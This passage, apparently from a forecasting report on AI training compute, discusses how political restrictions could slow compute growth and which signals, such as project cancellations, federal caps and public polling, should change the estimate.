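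Past trends can also understate political constraints. Most of the projects that opponents stopped in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later, so their loss does not appear in current compute. The safest approach is to start from a forecast that explicitly assumes no new restrictions, list the restrictions already in force in the years its data cover, and model only restrictions that are later added or removed and effects that are still to come.

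### What should change the estimate

Public estimates of training compute would show a slowdown only after a delay. If growth fell from 5× to 2× a year, compute would take about 14 months to fall a factor of three below its old trend, and even the best estimates for a single model have a margin of error that large. Earlier and more useful signs would be cancellations of financed projects or a statewide halt that covers sites already under construction. Either would justify a higher probability of slower growth within a year or two. A federal bill to cap the compute used in a training run would matter more than another reporting threshold, especially if the bill gained Republican support.

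Gallup's question is worth following as an indicator of national restrictions, despite its faults. A rise from under 0.5% to several percent during 2027 would support the Metaculus forecast. If the share stayed below 1% into 2028, that would be a reason to lower the estimated chance of a federal limit on training, but not of local limits on construction. An AI accident that injured people outside the industry could make both the poll and the estimate out of date within weeks.

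Signs of weaker restrictions would include a federal law that overrides local land-use decisions, military programmes that depend on a particular company's models, and government orders that concentrate chips in one company, as in *AI 2027*.

The absence of a restriction so far is only weak evidence that none will come. In the example, two years without one would raise the chance of reaching the end of 2030 unrestricted only from 48% to 56%, because most of the risk comes later. Those two years would also be weak evidence that the assumed rates were too high. Someone who initially gave a 50% chance each to the assumed rates and to rates half as high would still give the assumed rates a 48% chance.
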